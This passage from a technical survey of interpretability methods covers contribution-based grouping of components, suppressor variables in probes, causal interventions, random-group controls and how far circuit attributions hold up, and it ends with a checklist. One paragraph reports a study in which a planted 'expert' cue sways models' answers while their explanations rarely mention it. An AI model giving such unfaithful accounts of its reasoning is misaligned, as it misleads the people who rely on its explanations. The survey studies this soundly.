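In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) use this idea in a method called CODEC. They tested it mainly on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. For each of 50,000 images, they used integrated gradients to measure how much each channel in a layer contributed to the highest logit. A channel is a group of units that apply the same filter to different parts of the image. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions instead of on activations. The autoencoder described each image with a few modes and reconstructed the contributions with an average $R^2$ of 0.85.

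Although the autoencoder never saw the class labels, its modes matched the classes better than individual channels did. They also matched better than modes trained on activations, especially in the middle layers. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely related to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on other classes. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and almost nothing else. Achieving the same effect with activation modes took more channels.

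The standard version of CODEC requires both modes and loadings to be non-negative, so it can't represent a component like D, which opposes the rest of its group. Melander and colleagues found that removing the restriction on the modes hardly changed reconstruction accuracy, but a good average fit can still miss opposition that matters for a particular decision. They also applied CODEC to models of the retina, where it identified combinations of simulated interneurons that act together and helped explain how the cells' responses to visual patterns change over time.

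Similar work on language models often groups components by activation. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) factorises MLP activations into combinations of neurons that are active together. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) groups SAE features from different layers and ablates each group. For most of the relations it tested, such as translating a word into another language, only a few groups had significant effects. Components can be active together because they represent something in the prompt that does not affect the current answer.

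Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by contribution instead. They give each neuron in an attribution graph two profiles. One measures how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation, and the other measures how much the neuron contributes to each of the top output logits. For two neurons whose profiles have similarities $a$ and $b$, the combined score is

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

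with negative similarities set to zero. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same tokens but have opposite effects on the output score 0.

Arora and colleagues tested the grouping on the two-step questions about state capitals. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs under three standard clustering methods. But the groups weren't sharply separated, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers had to choose the number of groups themselves.

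Keeping opposing neurons in separate groups makes it easier to steer the model by strengthening a group. But it makes cues harder to identify, because B and D would end up in different groups even though they follow the same property. ADAG also compares neurons within each prompt and then averages the results, so its groups reflect which neurons have similar functions more than which ones vary together across prompts.

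### Suppressors in probe readouts

A linear probe can give a large weight to a component that doesn't carry the cue. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings. One channel records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and another records only the heartbeat, $x_2 = d$. The weights $(1, -1)$ recover the signal exactly, since $(s + d) - d = s$. The two weights are equal in size, although the second channel contains none of the signal.

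A variable like $x_2$ is a *suppressor*, which has no statistical relationship with the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes suppressors from confounders, which influence both the target and another variable.

To find out where the signal appears, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights $w$ into an *activation pattern*:

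$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}(x)\, w}{\text{Var}(w \cdot x)}$$

Here $\text{Cov}(x)$ is the table of covariances between the entries of $x$. If the signal and the heartbeat are independent and both have variance 1, then

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal. The covariance decomposition gives the same result, since the channels contribute $s + d$ and $-d$ to the probe's score and their covariances with it are 1 and 0. In a transformer, a head that cancels noise from an earlier head could have a large contribution on every prompt but no covariance with the probe's score.

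Whether a suppressor is important depends on the question. Wilming and colleagues call a variable important only if it is statistically related to the target. By this definition, methods that use the weights, remove a variable or shuffle its values all overstate the importance of suppressors. But the probe does depend on the suppressor, since its score would be noisier without it. The activation pattern is therefore the right tool for finding where a cue appears, and ablation for finding what a readout depends on.

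A probe's weights and its pattern differ greatly in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines 150 probes that separate two classes of internal states in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the two classes' average states, with a median similarity of 0.99. This is expected because the pattern and that difference always point in the same direction for an unpenalised least-squares probe.

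### Accurate probes that the model ignores

Probe weights can also point in a direction that has almost no effect on the model. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens. If we describe the activations with uncorrelated directions (their principal components), the weight on direction $v$ for a target $f$ is

$$w_v = \frac{\text{Cov}(v, f)}{\text{Var}(v) + \lambda/n}$$

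where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty. Consider a direction with variance 4 and covariance 1, and another with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.25 and 10, so the almost motionless direction dominates the probe. If $\lambda/n$ is 1, they become 0.2 and 0.001.

Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. To test a probe's direction, they took the activation's value along that direction for one person and copied it into the prompt for another. If the model uses the direction, its prediction should move towards the first person's decade of birth. They compared the probes with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by optimising the results of such interventions:

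| Direction | Error in decoding the year | Error after intervention | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe was the most accurate on the data used to fit it, but intervening along its direction was no better than doing nothing. Testing the probe on new data would have exposed the problem here, but not in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task. In that model, the unpenalised probe decoded new data about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but intervening along its direction still had almost no effect on the output.

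A ridge penalty helps, but Emneby and colleagues chose its strength by testing interventions, so they don't show that every ridge probe will work. Too strong a penalty made the interventions worse again. As the penalty grows, the probe's weights approach the unpenalised probe's activation pattern, so that pattern isn't necessarily the best direction for changing the model's behaviour either.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) argue more generally in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that ordinary prompts show how the output changes only along the directions in which their activations vary, but an intervention can move the activation in a new direction. When they ablated single SAE features in four combinations of model and SAE, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17% to 35%. The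 probe read only the last position, so it predicted no change for features that were active only earlier, which may explain why it did worse than chance.

### Varying the cue alone

Interpreting components as a decision cue first requires a pair of prompts that differ only in the proposed cue. Such pairs are easier to make with artificial prompts. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 symbols of two kinds and varied the number of each kind while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They measured the logit difference between two arbitrary words, such as "various" and "successful".

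Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much their DLA scores changed with the counts, then searched for small sets that worked well together. They selected a separate set for each of four ways of ordering the symbols. Ablating these sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 66% to 92% of the effect. The sets also worked for counts not used in the search.

But the cue isn't only the number of symbols. Rearranging the symbols without changing their counts moved the readout by 0.32 to 1.85, and in one ordering the shift was larger than the whole effect of the counts. Heads selected for one ordering often failed on another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that changing the counts also changes the symbols' positions, so some of these heads may be responding to position.

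A similar problem arises in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), which studies whether a model's explanation of its answer depends on what caused that answer. The prompts contain a sentence such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X is always wrong. In three models, adding this cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the cue.

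To test whether the explanation depends on the cue, Eftekharizadeh kept the model's answer fixed at X and changed the cue to name a different wrong option. This changes which option the expert recommends, but it also makes the expert disagree with the answer, so either difference could cause a change in the explanation.

### Patching the group and its members

If a group of components carries the cue, patching all of them with their values from a prompt without the cue should change the readout as much as removing the cue does. In the four-prompt example, patching B, C and D on prompt 1 with their values from prompt 3 lowers the readout by 3, from 4.5 to 1.5, which is the full effect of removing the cue.

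If we overlook D and patch only B and C, the readout falls to 0.5, which is 133% of the effect. A result above 100% therefore suggests that the group is missing a component with the opposite effect. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports this pattern in a study of how a model's yes or no to one question influences its next answer. In several smaller models, patching the ten highest-ranked heads reproduced 106% to 144% of the influence. Removing those heads reversed its direction, so the remaining heads must have had the opposite effect. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, ten heads reproduced only 28% to 40%.

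Patching one member and watching the others helps to determine how the group works. Suppose we change B from 1 to −1 on prompt 1 and let the other components respond:

| Response | Readout | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| C and D don't change | 2.5 | They follow the cue independently, or follow another property that accompanies it |
| C falls to −1 | 0.5 | B feeds C |
| C rises to 2 | 3.5 | C is a backup for B |
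| D rises to 0.5 | 3.5 | D is a counterweight to B |

The last two rows have the same readout, so we need to record the individual contributions as well. If nothing else changes, we still need new prompts to find out whether B and C follow the same property.

### Held-out prompts and matched random groups

When we select components because they vary with the readout, their fit to the prompts we used is partly due to chance. We should therefore fix the group before testing it on new prompts. We should also compare the effect of patching it with the effect of patching random groups that have the same number of components in each layer, since patching any large enough group may change the output.

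*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) follows this procedure. It selects heads and neurons on training examples, tests them individually and together on other examples, and compares every set with five random sets matched by layer. *Written Once, Read Differently* ranks heads on half its data and patches them on the other half. In that second half, ten random heads reproduced at most 10% of the influence in any model.

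Li and colleagues also tested their heads on a different kind of prompt. The model read sixteen short reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, then answered whether more reports supported one state than the other. Ablating eight heads selected only on symbolic prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for matched random sets. The heads matter for this task, but they might affect yes-or-no answers in general rather than the comparison of evidence.

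An impressive result can look much weaker when compared with results from random groups of components. In an early experiment with a different type of cue and only 35 questions, Eftekharizadeh found that 24 of 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer. This was 2.85 times as much as random components matched by layer and type, which implies that the random sets recovered about 32%. When Eftekharizadeh measured the effect over the whole sequence instead of at one position, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect.

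Copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation changed the readout by 0.194. As a control, copying them from a run with a different cue changed it by 0.189. Almost all the effect therefore came from inserting activations, regardless of which cue they came from.

Eftekharizadeh also fitted directions that predict which option the cue named. In one model, removing such a direction had a larger effect than removing a random direction with typical activation geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Controls matched only on the number of components, their layers or the activation geometry would not have revealed this. When a fitting procedure selects the group or direction, the control should come from the same procedure run on scrambled cue labels.

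## Checking whether an attribution holds up

High faithfulness shows that the chosen components can produce a behaviour when everything else is ablated, but not that they are the only components that could, or that another researcher would find the same ones.

### Why a faithful circuit needn't be the only one

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A model's input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. This is an OR gate whose two inputs carry the same information. To test a circuit, we set every component outside it to 0:

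| | $X=0$ | $X=1$ | $X=0$, A set to 1 | $X=0$, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual faithfulness test covers only the first two columns, and three circuits pass it. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. Swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them, and a search that returns only A has picked it arbitrarily.

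Intervening on single components gives a unique answer again. If $X$ is 0 and we set A to 1, the full model outputs 1. The circuit with only B still outputs 0, so it fails. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. Removing the same component from the circuit and the full model, as Wang and colleagues did in their completeness test, also works. If $X$ is 1 and we set A to 0, the full model still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0.

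In a large model, we don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and a redundant pathway may matter only on some prompts. When the evidence can't distinguish the explanations, *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all of them. Here, that would mean reporting that either pathway is enough.

### How many explanations researchers have found

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many circuits within it computed XOR without error, and the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as several different combinations of logic gates.

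They also worked in the other direction, starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found each one perfectly implemented in several places, meaning that copying neuron values from one input to another always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. So interventions don't always give a unique answer, although they did in the OR example.

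Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2. They trained a mask over its roughly 32,500 connections, set the unselected connections to zero, and penalised the selection of any connection that an earlier search had selected. On the IOI task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the correct name the higher score every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both circuits. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the two circuits shared between 5% and 11% of their connections, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

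In 20 searches on IOI, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. The circuits have more in common than this count reflects, because those 11 connections alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, and just three of them did so 86.7% of the time. Removing the three from the other circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance. Chen and colleagues argue that these three aren't essential, because they found good circuits without them when they searched separately for each order of the names.

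The three connections run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and from the head to the output. This is odd because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the correct name's logit in the intact model. Zero ablation may explain this. With no input to its queries and keys, the head should attend equally to every position and lower each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs. "Bob" occurs twice, so "Alice" ends up with the higher logit. If so, the circuit gets the right answer through a computation that the intact model doesn't perform.

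A comment on the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that a search that can ablate many parts of a large model can find a combination whose effects cancel so that the model still gives the right answer. A tiny circuit then looks sufficient even though the ablated parts matter. The comment suggests ablating random subsets instead of everything at once.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of neurons small enough to test every subset. The models were given questions that require an intermediate answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model must identify Simba before it can answer Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer. This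 made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the Lion King question, four to eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. Often two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, with two disjoint subsets that did |
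|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

These subsets needn't be backups for each other, as A and B are. Suppose a model prefers "Scar" by 3 logits and each of four neurons can lower that preference by 2. Any two of them are enough to change the answer, so there are two disjoint pairs even though the neurons' effects are additive. The results fit this additive explanation fairly well. A scaled sum of the individual effects explained 84% to 90% of the variance between subsets, depending on the model. Disjoint subsets were also more common when the model's original preference was weak. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a preference below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 others. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results.

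### Whether different circuits compute different things

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different connections can implement the same computation. In their copying task, the model has to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They drew the tokens from four bands of training-data frequency and from a mixed set, then ran ACDC on three samples of each in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

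The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and looked different. But connections that ACDC selected for only one frequency band also improved performance on the others. The connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Direct ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit comparison detected the difference. The main result is therefore unlikely to be due to an insensitive test, although it doesn't rule out differences at particular token positions or between features within a component.

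Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports a measurement that points the other way. Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings from published implementations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. If they were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement $p_o$ with the rate $p_e$ expected by chance:

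$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed about as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

This is good evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable, but weak evidence that the accurate ones use different mechanisms. If two circuits are each right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of 0. The full model almost never prefers the wrong name, so those errors may come from the ablation rather than the mechanism. A third of Mahale's circuits also had only ten connections, and circuits that small did little better than guessing.

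Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the tokens but kept the search method and threshold the same for each model, whereas Mahale changed the method, ablation, metric and circuit size. One method could keep finding versions of the same computation even if different methods find circuits that behave differently.

The overlap between two circuits' components can't show whether the circuits function alike or differently. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that circuits from edge attribution patching shared most of their components with published circuits but were less faithful than circuits from EAP-IG, the method's integrated-gradients variant. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative, if both circuits perform the task well.

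### How analytic choices change the result

The IOI circuit's published faithfulness of 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, with a median well above 100% when they kept the circuit's token positions.
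- Replacing outputs with values from another prompt instead of averages lowered it.
- Ignoring the token positions in the circuit lowered it.
- Using more prompts to calculate the averages raised it. A companion post, also titled *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, reports that averages over about four prompts reproduce the 87%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether its logit difference is divided by the full model's before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Dividing for each prompt first gave their circuit a substantially higher score. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the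 model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer with a known algorithm to show why no single ablation is correct. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token to its attention head. This information is the same for every prompt, so swapping in values from another prompt has no effect and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, which makes the connection necessary. Three search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit used the same type of ablation as the search. The type of ablation therefore helps define the task the circuit has to explain.

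The same issue can make a group of neurons look more informative than it is. In another experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effects of the chosen neurons were close to additive and carried over to new questions. But replacing their activations with values from questions about other capitals hardly changed the answer. The activations were nearly constant, so the neurons supplied a background signal that the model depends on rather than information about a particular city.

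Mahale measured how much such choices matter in combination. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, so Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement. The statement says whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and how large it is. Two statements drawn at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common one, at 41%, placed a large circuit in the early layers, while the runner-up, at 28%, placed a small one in the late layers. Standardising any one setting helped only a little:

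| Setting held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt template | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. Among circuits with the same number of connections, the statements differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits. So the circuits found by the searches agree more often than random ones, but not often enough for two analysts to expect the same answer. These percentages come from one model and one task, and just over half the circuits come from one of the four metrics, because most candidates failed the other three.

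A smaller change in the threshold can leave a conclusion intact. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used the next threshold up or down, circuit size changed by a factor of two or three, but their measure of how well circuits transferred between frequency bands changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

Details irrelevant to the task can also change the circuit. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from edge attribution patching by changing only the names in the IOI prompts, and from ACDC by changing only the order in which it visited the heads in each layer. Edge pruning gave more consistent circuits when they had to match the model's whole probability distribution than when they only had to get the answer right. The least similar pair shared 34% of their connections in the first case and 6% in the second. Fewer circuits can meet the stricter target, although some of the shared connections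 may help reproduce the rest of the distribution rather than perform the task.

Another option is to avoid counterfactual prompts. *Beyond Patching* averages gradients over paraphrases of the same prompt, then looks for directions that different examples of the task share. Its ten highest-ranked heads for IOI in GPT-2 small all belong to the published circuit. This is encouraging, but matching one published circuit can't show that the circuit is unique.

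### Consistency and specificity

An attribution may hold up under all these changes and still give little information about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests two further properties on six tasks and five models. A circuit is *consistent* if the same components matter on most examples of the task, and *specific* if it matters more for that task than for others.

For each of 1,000 examples, the study takes the highest-scoring 10% of components as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains every component that appears in at least half of these. Consistency is then the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

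$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, the study ablates circuits and records how much accuracy falls on 200 other examples. If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the *specificity gap* is the difference, 5 points.

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
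|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but barely specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. Removing the components that appear in only one of two tasks' circuits usually hurts other tasks about as much as their own. The exception is addition, where removing them eliminates 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

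Neurons show the opposite pattern, as do SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. Yavuz's neuron groups were similarly narrow. Their effects carried over to rewordings of the same question, but they had little effect on other questions.

An attribution can be correct without being specific to one task, because models may reuse general-purpose parts for many tasks. But an attribution that finds those parts can't explain how the model does addition in particular, and anyone who edits them to change one behaviour should expect to change others.

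### A checklist

These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

1. **Compare the result with random components.** Use at least 20 random sets, matched by layer and type. If none of 20 does as well as the chosen set, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If many do, there is no evidence that the chosen components are special. For a probe or a learned mask, repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. Its own experiment found that probes for sentiment in the language model BERT beat random guessing at every layer, but at no layer significantly beat probes on randomised copies of BERT.

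2. **Test on held-out prompts.** Start with prompts of the same kind, then try new wordings and templates. Look at individual prompts as well as the average. Failure on prompts of the same kind means that the selection fitted accidents of the original sample. If the attribution fails only on new templates, it may still be right for the original ones, but the claim should cover only those.

3. **Repeat the test with a second type of ablation.** If zero ablation has an effect but values from other prompts don't, the components probably supply a constant background rather than information about the prompt. If a circuit is sufficient only under zero ablation, the ablation may have created the computation, as it may have done in the three-connection IOI circuit.

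4. **Test both sufficiency and necessity.** Faithfulness measures the first and completeness the second. If the circuit is sufficient but not necessary, the list is incomplete. If it is necessary but not sufficient, either it lacks important components or it consists of general-purpose parts that every task needs. Ablating it on an unrelated task will help to tell these apart. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that many published circuits fail strict versions of these two tests, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* offers statistical tests that don't require searching through other circuits.

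5. **Rerun the search with new seeds.** Change the sample of prompts, the random starting point and any arbitrary ordering, such as the order of the heads. If the circuits differ, test each one on the other samples. If they all still work, the differences are probably an accident of the search, and the components that appear in most runs are the safest ones to report. If they don't, the search hasn't found a stable mechanism, and no single run deserves an interpretation.

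6. **Search for a disjoint alternative.** Run the same method again with a penalty on the components already selected, and hold the second circuit to the same standards as the first. If it passes, the original is *a* circuit for the task, not *the* circuit, and any claim that the model depends on those particular components has to go. Changing single components in the full model and in both circuits may then show that one circuit is wrong or that the model uses both. If the search finds no alternative, the case for the original is stronger, but another search method might still find one.
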